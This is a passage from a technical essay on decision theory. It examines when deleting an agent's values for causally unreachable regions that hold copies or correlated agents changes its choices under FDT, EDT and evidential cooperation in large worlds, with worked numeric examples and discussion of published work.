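The case of reasoners who are merely similar is the least settled. One commenter on the post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that FDT needs a measure of when two agents are similar enough for a given decision. Without it, the commenter says, even fully solving the problem of logical counterfactuals would yield only "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with exact copies. EDT agents have trouble here too. SMK concedes that agents who start from different rough principles and improve them over time may end up only weakly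 correlated.

A case from Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* shows why the choice of standard matters. Somebody is deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make their life miserable. They value existing, even miserably, and believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent has children and lives miserably. The father's decision lies in the past, an unreachable region. Under CDT, the agent can ignore the value of having been born, because their choice has no causal effect on it. Under FDT, they can ignore it only if they and their father are different enough. On the strict definition they are, since the father had other beliefs and memories. On a looser standard that counts anybody who follows the same theory in the same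 kind of situation, the agent must include that value, and it determines the choice. Schwarz offers the case as a reason to reject FDT, but it is a stronger objection to the looser standard.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

All of this assumes that an agent can sensibly ask what would happen if its decision function returned a different answer. One objection is that the agent has to compare what happens if the function returns "save" with what happens if it returns "spend", when the function returns only one of them on a given input. Mathematical facts could not have been otherwise, so at least one of the two cases is impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and they have no agreed method for assigning probabilities to what follows from one.

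Yudkowsky and Soares accept the argument's premises and call the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function altogether, but found that this doesn't help, because the agent would still have to imagine its predictors responding as if its actual function had behaved differently. They regard the difficulty as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be impossible for the conjecture to be false.

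Schwarz sees a more basic difficulty. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if we falsely suppose that FDT recommends taking both boxes, it follows that the second box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. He adds that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether an agent that imagines its function returning a different answer to one problem should hold the function's answers to other problems fixed.

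These problems affect pruning differently. If everything follows from an impossible supposition, an FDT agent has no usable expected utilities, with or without the colony in its utility function. The designer then can't use the equivalence claim to justify pruning, because the claim compares two rankings and neither would exist. If the only problem is what to hold fixed, the agent has rankings, but it is uncertain how far its decision reaches. Suppose that imagining a different answer to "poor harvest" also changes the answer to "good harvest". Then a ruler with a good harvest today depends on the agent's decision about a poor one, and less of the distant region is idle.

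In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. He is a causal decision theorist, but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. His reply depends on an ambiguity in what it means for an agent's algorithm to have had a different output. Although the number eight could not have been nine, the number of planets could have been, because the solar system could have had another planet. Similarly, a particular function could not have had a different output, but "my decision algorithm, whatever it is" could have, because the agent could have run a different algorithm. Most people don't know what function describes their decisions, so it is natural for them to suppose that they run a different one. The exception is an agent that is certain it would have the same algorithm whatever the algorithm's output.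 Kocurek thinks this is rare among humans but may be true of artificial agents that can read their own source code.

Kocurek argues that this reading preserves FDT's verdicts in the smoking lesion problem and in problems with a predictor. A predictor responds to the agent's algorithm, so a different algorithm would have produced a different prediction. An independent copy beyond the horizon doesn't respond to the agent. If the agent had run a different program, a ruler whose program arose separately would presumably still have run the old one. On this reading, the colony seems to become idle, and causal pruning is safe for this part of the agent's values. If the two programs have a common source, the result depends on whether the agent imagines changing its own copy or the source, which is the same choice that separates the physical graph from the logical-causal one.

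For agents covered by the exception, Kocurek defends counterpossibles directly. He treats an impossible supposition as a shift in what the agent's terms mean. The agent considers interpretations on which "F" names a function that returns "spend", and the theorist who describes the agent can assign ordinary, coherent probabilities to those interpretations. This answers Schwarz's worry about coherence, but it doesn't settle which reinterpretations are reasonable, which Kocurek says depends on context. The colony's status depends on which reinterpretation is reasonable. The tie holds if the agent reinterprets "F" in its descriptions of both the ruler and itself, but disappears if the agent reinterprets "F" only in its description of itself.

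The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to turn the supposition into a procedure. The agent forgets any observations downstream of its decision, cuts the arrows into its decision node and conditions on that node having a given value. To find the arrows between logical facts, the agent starts with an intuitive guess and checks it against its probabilities, since a causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are known. This check fails when the agent already knows the facts, because facts it is certain of show no correlation. The post suggests that the agent could return to an earlier state of knowledge, or could check whether the shortest arguments for two facts share structure, so that proving both together takes less work than proving each separately.

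An exact copy easily passes this last test, because the same proof of what the program returns applies to both the agent and the ruler. Two approximations of the same theory would probably share part of their proofs. But this overlap is symmetrical, so it does not by itself establish an arrow, and the post concedes that a proper formalisation could not rely on the intuitive guess. The post therefore only partly answers the objection that nobody can say how to build the graph.

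The post also leaves open whether the agent should cut the incoming arrows, which matters a great deal for the colony. Cutting them produces SMK's result, in which the choices of an agent that approximates the theory differently have no effect. Leaving them in place keeps the tie but can make the agent waste money. Suppose an agent has proved that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, although burning the money does nothing to keep it alive. The agent burns the money if it leaves the arrows in place, but not if it cuts them.

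### Which function a physical system computes

The logical tie requires two physical systems to compute the same function, but MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no real fact about whether a given physical process implements a given algorithm. He also objects that the theory makes the rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world.

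The first of these claims is easiest to see with labels. Suppose the agent's machine shows 1 for "save" and 0 for "spend", and the ruler's machine shows the reverse. The two machines compute opposite functions if we go by the symbols, but the same function if we go by what the symbols mean. This ambiguity seems harmless for the colony, because the agent cares whether grain goes into the store, and that physical effect gives it a reason to prefer one reading.

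It is harder to say how much of two programs must match. The ruler's program might differ from the agent's on a single input that never arises, or it might reach the same answers by a different route. Yudkowsky and Soares say they speak of a shared logical object only to simplify their exposition, and remain agnostic about what such objects are. Another possible reply is Steiner's view that nodes are practical devices. Neither reply gives a standard that two careful people would have to apply in the same way. The objection about small changes also has some force. In the two 99% cases, moving the errors from after the shared calculation to before it barely altered the correlation but took the colony from fully relevant to idle.

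If MacAskill is right, there is often no fact about whether a distant region contains a copy. In those cases, the claim that pruning is harmless for an FDT agent would be neither true nor false. Neither the designer defending the deletion nor a critic opposing it could rest their case on whether the colony holds copies.

Neither objection would be enough to justify causal pruning, because an agent could still follow EDT. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to an evidential agent whether it thinks of itself as a body or as an algorithm, since evidence about its own choice is evidence about the choices of agents like it. Such an agent needs only a correlation between its choice and the ruler's, not counterpossibles or a fact about which function the ruler computes. As long as that correlation exists, the colony's welfare is relevant to the agent's decision. The usual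 way to estimate a correlation is to observe what similar agents do when they face the same decision. Nobody can observe rulers beyond the horizon, so the estimate has to come from similar agents nearby or from reasoning about how such agents are likely to think.

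## When the tie changes the decision and when it cancels out

An FDT agent with a copy beyond the horizon can't treat the colony as irrelevant, but deleting the colony from its utility function might not change what it does. The choice that is better for the colony may also be better at home, or the colony's share of the stakes may be too small to outweigh the stakes at home.

### Splitting the difference between two options

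If utility is separable, the gap between two options' expected utilities under FDT splits into a local part and a distant part. MacDermott and colleagues don't state this split, but it follows from their definition of FDT in one line. For the choice between saving grain and spending it,

EU(save) − EU(spend) = L + D

L = E[u | do(F(x) = save)] − E[u | do(F(x) = spend)]

D = E[v | do(F(x) = save)] − E[v | do(F(x) = spend)]

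Here u is the value of what happens at home and v the value of what happens in the colony. The original agent chooses by the sign of L + D, and the pruned agent by the sign of L alone. If L is not zero, they choose differently only if D has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. Pruning is therefore safe when D has the same sign as L or a smaller magnitude. If L is zero, any nonzero D makes a difference, because the pruned agent is indifferent and the original is not.

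Both parts use the intervention on the decision rule, so L is not the score a causal decision maker would compute. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, all of the agent's winnings belong to L, so a pruned FDT agent still cooperates.

In an example where the two parts conflict, spending the grain is worth 5 at home this year and saving it is worth 3, so L is −2. A thriving colony is worth 40 to the agent, and as before it has a 90% chance of thriving if its ruler saves and a 40% chance if its ruler spends. If the ruler is an exact copy of the agent, D is 0.5 × 40 = 20. The original agent saves, by a margin of 18, and the pruned agent spends.

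A much weaker tie could still decide the matter. If the agent's saving raises the chance that the ruler saves by a fraction k, then D is 20k, which outweighs the local loss once k passes 0.1. The dispute over similar reasoners matters for two agents who approximate the same theory and agree 98% of the time. D is about 19 if the agent conditions on its choice and 0 if it intervenes, so it would save on the first method and spend on the second. The dispute would not matter if a thriving colony were worth only 3, because D would be at most 1.5 and the agent would spend on either method.

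With more than two options, pruning is safe if the option that is best at home still beats or equals every rival once the agent adds the distant part. (If it only equals one, the original agent is indifferent where the pruned agent is not.)

### Copies in the same circumstances

Perfect correlation turns out to be harmless in one important case. Suppose there are N copies, including the agent itself. All receive the same input, face the same options and get the same results from them, and utility is the sum of the local values at all N places. If the shared function returns a, every copy does a, and the total is

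EU(a) = N · u(a)

Multiplying every option's score by the same positive number can't change which is highest. Suppose saving is worth 5 at each place and spending is worth 3. An agent that is one of two copies compares 10 with 6, and an agent that is one of a million compares 5 million with 3 million. An agent that has forgotten its copies compares 5 with 3. All three save. D is (N − 1) · L, which has the same sign as L. This result is derived from the formula above and has no source beyond FDT's definition.

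The result also holds if the agent isn't impartial. If the agent gives each distant place a weight w relative to home, the gap between the options is L · [1 + w(N − 1)], which has the same sign as L whenever w is zero or more. An agent that cares about the colony a hundredth as much as about home therefore makes the same choice. Only a negative weight, which means the agent wants the colony to do badly, can change the choice. With one copy and a weight of −2, for example, saving scores 5 − 10 = −5 and spending scores 3 − 6 = −3, so the agent spends at home in order to have the colony spend too.

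The copy does not have to be reliable either. If the ruler does the opposite of the shared answer with probability ε, D is (1 − 2ε) · L. Even a ruler that always does the opposite only brings the total gap to zero. It takes two such rulers to reverse the ranking. The total is then 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 if the agent saves and both rulers spend, but 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 if the agent spends and both rulers save.

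Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, stresses that the right decision can depend on how identical copies value each other. He distinguishes agents who want the highest total wellbeing, those who want the highest average, and selfish ones who care nothing for their other copies. He adds that it isn't obvious that a person would give up one chocolate so that a copy of them could have three. These differences have no effect in the present case, where a fixed number of copies are in identical circumstances. The total is N · u(a), and the average and the selfish value are both u(a), so all three agents rank the options alike. The differences matter in problems such as Sleeping Beauty, where a coin toss determines whether the same person wakes once, or twice with her memory erased in between.

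A critic can't show that pruning would go wrong merely by pointing out that the colony holds an exact copy. The critic also has to show that the copy is in a different situation, or that what happens there bears on the value of what happens here.

### Copies in different circumstances

Suppose the agent and the ruler can each build or save, and the two regions reward these differently. The numbers are invented for illustration.

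| Choice | Value at home | Value in the colony | Total if both copies do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Save | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose also that the copies can't tell the regions apart. Each has the same map, which shows both regions and all four numbers but doesn't mark the reader's location. Their inputs are then identical, so the shared function gives both the same answer. For building over saving, L is 5 − 3 = 2 and D is 1 − 6 = −5. The original agent saves. If the designer deletes the colony from the shared program, it builds, and the total falls from 9 to 6.

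That result depends on how the designer words the edit. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who each believe in "my country right or wrong". Their preferences are identical when phrased with "my", but differ if they live in different countries and each replaces "my country" with its name. The designer has the same two options. If the designer names the region, the program values only what happens at home, and this is the version that builds.

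The other is to have the program value whatever region it is in. A copy that thinks it equally likely to be in either place then scores building at (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 and saving at (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5. These scores are half the totals, so the copy saves, as the original did. If value is separable and impartial and the set of places is fixed, an agent that cares only about its own surroundings, and gives equal credence to being in each place, ranks options as if it cared about every place.

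But the agent must have the right degree of uncertainty about where it is. With credence c that it is at home, it scores building at 1 + 4c and saving at 6 − 3c, so it builds once c exceeds 5/7. A program that wrongly assumes it is at home will build in both places. A designer who has never heard of the colony could easily make this mistake, which has the same effect as naming the region.

If the map does mark the reader's position, the inputs differ, and the agent can adopt a policy with a separate answer for each input.

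| Policy | Value at home | Value in the colony | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in both | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Save in both | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Build at home, save in the colony | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Save at home, build in the colony | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The best policy is to build at home and save in the colony, and the agent can find it one input at a time because the total is a sum of two terms that each depend on the answer to only one input. Changing the answer to "home" leaves the colony as it was, so D is zero at that input and the agent builds with or without the edit. Likewise, in the colony, a ruler that values only its own surroundings saves. Two agents can therefore run the same program and share the same values without either needing to think about the other. This argument assumes that supposing a different answer to one input leaves the answers to others fixed, which FDT's defenders haven't settled.

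Between a blank map and an accurate one are maps that are sometimes wrong. If each copy's map shows its true position with probability s, a policy of building on "home" and saving on "colony" is worth

[5s + 3(1 − s)] + [6s + 1(1 − s)] = 4 + 7s

Following the maps beats saving in both places, which is worth 9, only if the probability s that a map is right is above 5/7. The agent should therefore save if the maps are right 60% of the time, but follow them if they are right 90% of the time, for an expected value of 10.3. A copy that values its own surroundings switches from saving to following the map at the same value of s, since its credence in being at home after reading "home" is s. A copy that values the home region by name builds whatever the map shows, and so never gets more than 6.

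In *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, Brian Tomasik (2016) applies reasoning of this kind to the choice between helping people soon and trying to improve the far future. He considers the possibility that most copies of us live in fairly short-lived simulations of the past, run by very advanced civilisations. If so, somebody who helps others in the short run does so many times over, but attempts to shape the far future don't multiply in the same way because most of the copies are in simulations that end too soon.

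In a toy version that fits the formula, one original and n simulated copies can't tell which they are. Short-term help is worth h whichever of them gives it, while far-future work is worth H, but only if the original does it. Short-term help is better when (n + 1) · h is greater than H. An agent that believed it was the original, and gave no weight to the people in the simulations, would compare h with H and could undervalue short-term help by a factor of n + 1. The far future can still matter more if H is large enough. In the full essay, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik says that a plausible rough calculation still makes it several orders of magnitude more important. In that case the distant part is large and favours short-term help, but it doesn't change the decision.

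### Values that depend on both regions together

In all these examples, what happens in the colony doesn't change the value of what happens at home. Suppose instead that each region has room to preserve one of two species, S or T. Preserving S somewhere is worth 10, preserving T somewhere is worth 9, and preserving the same species in both regions adds nothing. The colony and the agent's home are otherwise alike, and the copies receive the same input.

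The split into L and D no longer applies, because the regions don't each contribute a fixed amount. Dai notes in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that an agent can use a separate utility function for each program, with a set of weights, if its preferences about one program are independent of what happens in another. The species require his more general form, a single utility function over all the histories.

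If the shared function returns S, both copies preserve S and the total is 10. If it returns T, the total is 9. But the function can also tell each copy to draw lots. Suppose each preserves S with probability p, and the draws are independent. At least one copy preserves S with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and at least one preserves T with probability 1 − p², so expected utility is

10 · [1 − (1 − p)²] + 9 · [1 − p²] = 9 + 20p − 19p²

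This is highest at p = 10/19, or about 53%, where it is about 14.3. An agent with a causally pruned utility function compares a local 10 with a local 9, so it preserves S. Its expected utility from drawing lots is 9 + p, which is highest at p = 1, so it never randomises. The pruned program preserves S in both places and gets 10.

The lots have to be physically independent. If each copy runs the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed, both get the same result, and the best they can do is 10. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can model a randomising agent as a deterministic one that observes a source of randomness before choosing. In that model, the lots can give the copies different inputs, though neither knows what the other has drawn.

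Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study the same structure in teams whose members share one payoff and must follow the same strategy. In one example, two identical self-driving taxis must serve a group going home and a group going to work. The team gets 1 if both taxis go to the same place and 2 if they split up. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which gives 1.5 on average.

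Maximising joint value doesn't always require randomising. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They receive 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If the robots randomise between b and c, the best they can do is for each to choose b with probability 1/10, but then exactly one chooses b only about 39% of the time, so they should all choose a instead.

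Replacing the distant region with its average contribution works for a causal decision maker but fails here, because the average depends on the agent's decision. Let q be the agent's estimate of the chance that the ruler preserves S. Preserving S at home is then worth 10 + 9(1 − q), and preserving T is worth 9 + 10q. An agent that is sure the ruler will preserve S therefore preserves T, for an expected 19. But the ruler reasons the same way, so both preserve T, for a total of 9. If the agent thinks the ruler is equally likely to preserve either, S looks slightly better, at 14.5 against 14, and both preserve S.

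Valuing its own surroundings doesn't help the pruned agent either, although it did with the unmarked map. *SSA and game theory* (Dai 2002) gives an early example of this failure. Two copies of one person must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are, and the person receives everything the two copies win.

| Choice | Copy A wins | Copy B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A good television | A stereo |
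| Option 2 | A worse television | A good television |

The person likes the worse television better than the stereo, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy that considers only its own prize picks option 2, which gives it an even chance of either television, over option 1, which gives it an even chance of a television or a stereo. Both copies reason this way, so the person gets two televisions. Dai points out that option 1 is better if the copies judge the prizes together, and that a copy which expects the other to choose option 1 has no reason to choose differently.

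An agent's attitude to risk can also link the regions. On its own, the earlier agent with square-root utility preferred a certain 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10. If every copy faces the same choice with its own independent coin, the preference depends on the number of copies. With two, the certain option is still better, with an expected utility of 2.83 against 2.70. With three, the gamble is better, at 3.55 against 3.46, because the copies' results partly average out. If one coin settled the result for all of them, the certain option would be better for any number of copies. So the agent needs to know how the copies' results are related, as well as how their choices are.

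When the copies' inputs differ, joint value has the opposite effect from separable value. If each map marks the reader's position, the copies can preserve S at home and T in the colony, for a total of 19. But they can't find this policy by considering one input at a time, because the value of preserving S at home is 10 or 19, depending on the colony copy's response to its own map, which the agent at home hasn't seen.

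A game in the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* isolates the problem. An experimenter puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms and tells each of them which of two buttons to press, which may or may not be the same one. Both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing otherwise. An agent told to press button 1 gains little from asking what follows if everybody told to press button 1 complies, since the other player may have been told to press button 2. If it chooses a rule for every instruction, it can see that "press what you're told" earns $500. One participant replies that the agent would obey anyway unless it thought that its own obedience made the other's less likely. That seems right for an agent that works with estimates, but an agent that acts only on what it can prove would need to choose a rule for every instruction.

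Pruning at each input was safe for building and saving, but it is unsafe for the species, even though the inputs differ. Each pruned copy values its own region's options at 10 and 9, so both preserve S, and the total is 10 instead of the 19 they would get by preserving different species.

### Whether the edit reaches the copy

So far the designer has edited the shared program, so the two machines have remained copies. If the designer edits only the machine at home, the results differ and are sometimes better. With the unmarked maps, the edited agent builds while the unedited ruler still saves, for a total of 11, compared with 9 for the two original programs. The edit gave the machines different programs, and without some such difference they would have acted alike.

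In the species example, editing only one machine does not change the expected total. Suppose the agent at home is edited to always preserve S, while the ruler keeps drawing lots and preserves S with probability 10/19. The expected total is 10 + 9 × 9/19, still about 14.3. This is an instance of the main theorem in Emmons and colleagues. They prove that in a team with a common payoff, any strategy that is locally best among those all members share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can improve the result by changing only its own behaviour. A designer who tested the edit on one machine, with the ruler's behaviour held fixed, would therefore miss the loss of 4.3 that appears only when both machines have the edit.

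If the colony arose in the same way, it may have a designer who is working through the same argument. If both designers prune their machines to care only about their own surroundings, both regions preserve S. The decision to prune is then tied to a distant decision in the same way as the agent's own choices, and a designer who accepts FDT has to evaluate it on that basis, even though the colony is out of reach and nobody is proposing to edit the ruler.

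Emmons and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of games, if the best strategy for copies that must act alike involves randomising, the team could always do better by letting its members' strategies differ. The species example has a gap of this kind, between 14.3 and 19. An edit to one machine could in principle close it, if the ruler could predict the edit and always preserved T.

### A checklist

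A tie makes pruning change an FDT agent's decision only if all four of the following conditions hold. They are derived from the examples and the formula above. If any one of them fails, an agent with separable values can safely prune for the decision at hand. An agent with non-separable values must still consider the distant region, as a causal decision maker would.

1. **A tied agent exists.** Something in the unreachable region computes the agent's decision function or one related to it, or predicts what the agent would do. Armstrong allows for ties that the parties partly create. He describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how one's decision relates to other agents' decisions that are true if the agents hold them.

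2. **Its choice affects something the original agent values.** If the ruler is a copy but storms alone determine how the colony fares, nothing in D changes. What the ruler itself values doesn't matter for this condition, although it may well affect whether the tie exists.

3. **Its input or its payoff is coupled to the agent's.** The copies may receive the same input, as with the unmarked maps, so that one answer has to serve for both. Or the value of one region's outcome may depend on the other's, as with the species. If their inputs differ and their payoffs simply add up, each can attend to its own region. A predictor that responds to what the agent would do on an input it never receives is also coupled to it, through the policy.

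4. **The distant effect outweighs the local stakes.** It has to favour a different option from the one that is best at home, and by a larger margin. An agent that is unsure about the first three conditions can estimate this margin by multiplying the probability that a tied agent exists, the shift in the distant outcome if it does, and the value of that outcome. With a 1% chance of a tied ruler, a shift of 50 percentage points and a colony worth 40, the distant part is 0.2, and a local difference of 2 settles the matter. For a colony worth 4,000 the distant part is 20, and the agent should act on it. The agent can't make this estimate unless it still knows what the colony is worth, and that is the number the designer proposes to delete.

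## Distant agents who value different things

So far the ruler of the colony has been a copy of the agent, with the same values. Suppose instead that the agent values forests and the ruler values libraries, wherever in the world these exist, but that the two still reason about decisions in much the same way. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that such agents can benefit each other without contact if each gives some weight to what the other wants. He called this idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

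"Superrationality" is Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating because similar reasoners will probably reach the same conclusion. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people get the same letter and must reply C or D without consulting each other. Replying C gives each of the others $2, and replying D gives oneself $5. As in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, replying D earns more whatever the others do, but each person gets $38 if all 20 reply C and $5 if all reply D.

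Hofstadter's players can benefit each other even though each cares only about their own bank account, because the organiser can pay into any account. Nobody can pay an agent beyond the horizon. An agent here can benefit it only by changing something nearby that it values, so the argument requires agents that care about what happens outside the region they can causally affect.

Oesterheld describes someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. They can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or create a happy and artistic society that is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. One of those agents cares about art and lives in a world that already has plenty of it, but also has a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If each acts on the other's values, both do much better by their own.

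### A compromise between forests and libraries

Suppose the agent can produce 4 units of forest, or compromise and produce 3 units of forest and 3 of libraries. The ruler can produce 4 units of libraries, or compromise in the same way. Let p be the probability that the ruler compromises given that the agent does, and q the probability that it compromises given that the agent refuses. Counting forests everywhere,

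EU(compromise) = 3 + 3p

EU(refuse) = 4 + 3q

Compromising is better when 3(p − q) is greater than 1, which means p − q must exceed 1/3. Each agent gets 6 units of what it wants if both compromise and 4 if both refuse.

The table compares three agents, with p at 80% and q at 20%. The causal decision maker gives the ruler a 50% chance of compromising, regardless of what the decision maker itself does.

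| Agent | Value of compromising | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, values forests everywhere | 5.4 | 4.6 | Compromise |
| CDT, values forests everywhere | 4.5 | 5.5 | Refuse |
| Any theory, values only forests at home | 3 | 4 | Refuse |

In the terms used earlier, the local part L is −1 and the distant part D is 3(p − q). A causal decision maker sets D to zero, and so does the designer's edit, which removes the forests in the colony from the agent's values. Under CDT the edit changes nothing, since the agent would refuse either way. Under EDT, if both designers make the edit, each original agent would count the result as a loss of 2 units. But the edited agents have 4 units instead of 3 by their own standards, so the gains from ECL give them no reason to want their old values back.

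Partial pruning can also change the agent's choice. If the agent gives forests in the colony a weight w relative to forests at home, it accepts only if p − q exceeds 1/(3w). At a weight of 1/2 the threshold is 2/3, and at any weight below 1/3 the agent refuses even if the correlation is perfect. With copies in identical circumstances, by contrast, any weight of zero or more led to the same choice.

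Jim Buhler's *Appendix* (2022) to an essay on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas derives the same threshold for a game with 3 units subtracted from every payoff. Alice assigns probability α to her decision being linked to Bob's, in which case the two decisions match. If they aren't linked, Bob cooperates with probability Γ. Then p − q equals α whatever the value of Γ, so Alice doesn't need to know how cooperative Bob would be on his own.

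This depends on the payoffs being additive, in which case the threshold is what a player loses by compromising divided by what the other player gains. If refusing while the other player compromises is worth one unit more, the payoffs are no longer additive, and the threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on Γ.

### Treutlein's model

There would be many real distant agents, and nobody would know exactly what they want. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) models this situation. Each player lives in a separate universe and has a type, which covers its values and abilities. Players of the same type are interchangeable. The players share a prior over types, and each updates on its own type. Treutlein assumes EDT, though he expects the analysis to carry over to other theories that take into account dependencies between similar agents. He also assumes finitely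 many players, a single decision to which they can commit, and, for most of his results, separable utility.

If there are n players, the expected utility of a player of type t is

EU = u(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is the value to type t of a type t′ player's action, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a type t player assigns to any other player being type t′. When n is large, the first term hardly matters. Most of what an agent loses by compromising then comes from the other players who share its values compromising too. A compromise benefits players of a given type if they expect to gain more from the other types than they lose in this way.

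In the forests and libraries example, suppose the agent wants forests and thinks that each other player wants libraries with probability b and forests otherwise. The average other player produces 4(1 − b) units of forest if everybody refuses to compromise and 3 units if everybody compromises, so compromise is better when b is above 1/4. If the agent is certain that everybody shares its values, there is nothing to trade.

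Treutlein represents beliefs about correlation with a joint probability distribution over all players' actions. Each player judges an action by what they expect the others to do given that action, as with p and q. He argues that the type probabilities can account for doubt about whether other players are similar enough, or accept this reasoning at all, by treating unresponsive players as additional types. He sets aside the question of what makes two decisions dependent.

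His main equilibrium result uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which the players share a joint belief about what everybody will do, and every action they might take is optimal conditional on taking it. Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes some players better off than in an ordinary equilibrium, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. With separable utility, in the ordinary equilibrium everybody pursues their own values, which gives 4 units each in the example. Mutual compromise gives 6, so it is a dependency equilibrium. But this only shows that some coherent set of beliefs supports cooperation. A player can also coherently believe that the choices are independent, and will then refuse to cooperate. Treutlein acknowledges that the result does little to narrow down what the players should believe.

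The possible gains depend on how quickly returns diminish. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Spending on Alice's values has constant returns, while spending on Bob's has diminishing returns. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16. In the compromise Treutlein prefers, Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's values and Bob spends 3.15 on Alice's, which raises their utilities to about 11.3 and 3.85.

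The gains also depend on how common agents with other values seem to be. Suppose there are two types with equal resources, and the value of spending on either good is the square root of the amount spent. In a large population, if each type thinks half the other players are of the other type, the best symmetric arrangement has everyone split their resources evenly between the two goods, and each type gains 41%. If each type thinks only a quarter are of the other type, players should give away 10% of their resources, and the gain falls to about 5%. If each type thinks only a tenth are, the gain is about 0.6%. Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease" because players give less to the other type and also put less weight on what they might receive from it. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly.

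The players also have to settle on the same compromise. Oesterheld proposes that everybody maximise one weighted sum of all their utility functions. Treutlein proves that, with separable utility and smooth trade-offs, players who use different weights miss out on possible gains. One way to set the weights is to rescale each utility function to the same variance, but Treutlein constructs a case in which this lowers one player's utility from 0 to −1 and raises the other's from 0 to 3, so the first player would have no reason to take part.

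He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everybody's gains over what they would have had without a deal. It's a plausible focal point because it follows from simple axioms that others might also discover. But it isn't obvious what players who never negotiate would have had without a deal. A subgroup might also do better by leaving the larger compromise. And sometimes two players who cooperate leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

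### Whether unlike agents are correlated enough

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017) is a running list of work on ECL. It includes a 2023 series of posts by Lukas Finnveden, a 2024 explainer and a set of objections and replies from the same year, both by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, and a 2025 podcast interview with Oesterheld. ECL is not currently one of the Center's research priorities. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* collects the ways ECL might affect practical decisions. Much of the disagreement, though, is about whether the premises hold for anybody.

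The first premise is that there are distant agents who reason much as we do but have different values. Oesterheld takes modern physics to suggest that we live in a vast universe or multiverse. If it is large enough, some of its inhabitants would presumably think about this problem as we do. They also seem likely to want different things, since a theory of choice such as EDT is compatible with almost any values.

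Those agents would rarely be close copies, so each correlation would probably be weak. Oesterheld replies that there may be enough agents to make up for this. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, one should expect 10 million more to do so. Agents who would never cooperate weaken this argument only by absorbing some of the benefits. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, add that if the agent's links to others are mostly independent of each other, it is close to certain to have some influence, so cooperating isn't a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge reward. It would be such a gamble only if the agent were probably linked either to everybody or to nobody, and nobody were much more likely.

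Some of the correlations could be negative, so that when one agent cooperates, others refuse, but Oesterheld thinks that few agents would evolve to reason as we do and then invert the answer. A group can also contain only a limited amount of negative correlation, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match.

A more serious objection is that large numbers don't help if the agent is mostly correlated with agents who already share its values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which this is plausible. In the forest example, the agent loses 1 unit for each forest-lover who compromises and gains 3 for each library-lover who does. Suppose there are 1,000 other forest-lovers and a million library-lovers. If the agent's compromising raises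 the chance that each other forest-lover compromises by 50 percentage points, it expects to lose 500 units from them, plus 1 from its own compromise. If it raises the chance for each library-lover by 0.01 percentage points, the agent expects to gain only 300 units and should refuse. At 0.1 points, it expects to gain 3,000 and should compromise.

Strengthening all the correlations by the same factor would hardly change the choice in either case. The choice depends on the ratio, which multiplying the size of the universe doesn't change. DiGiovanni has since written that his sceptical case "basically holds up".

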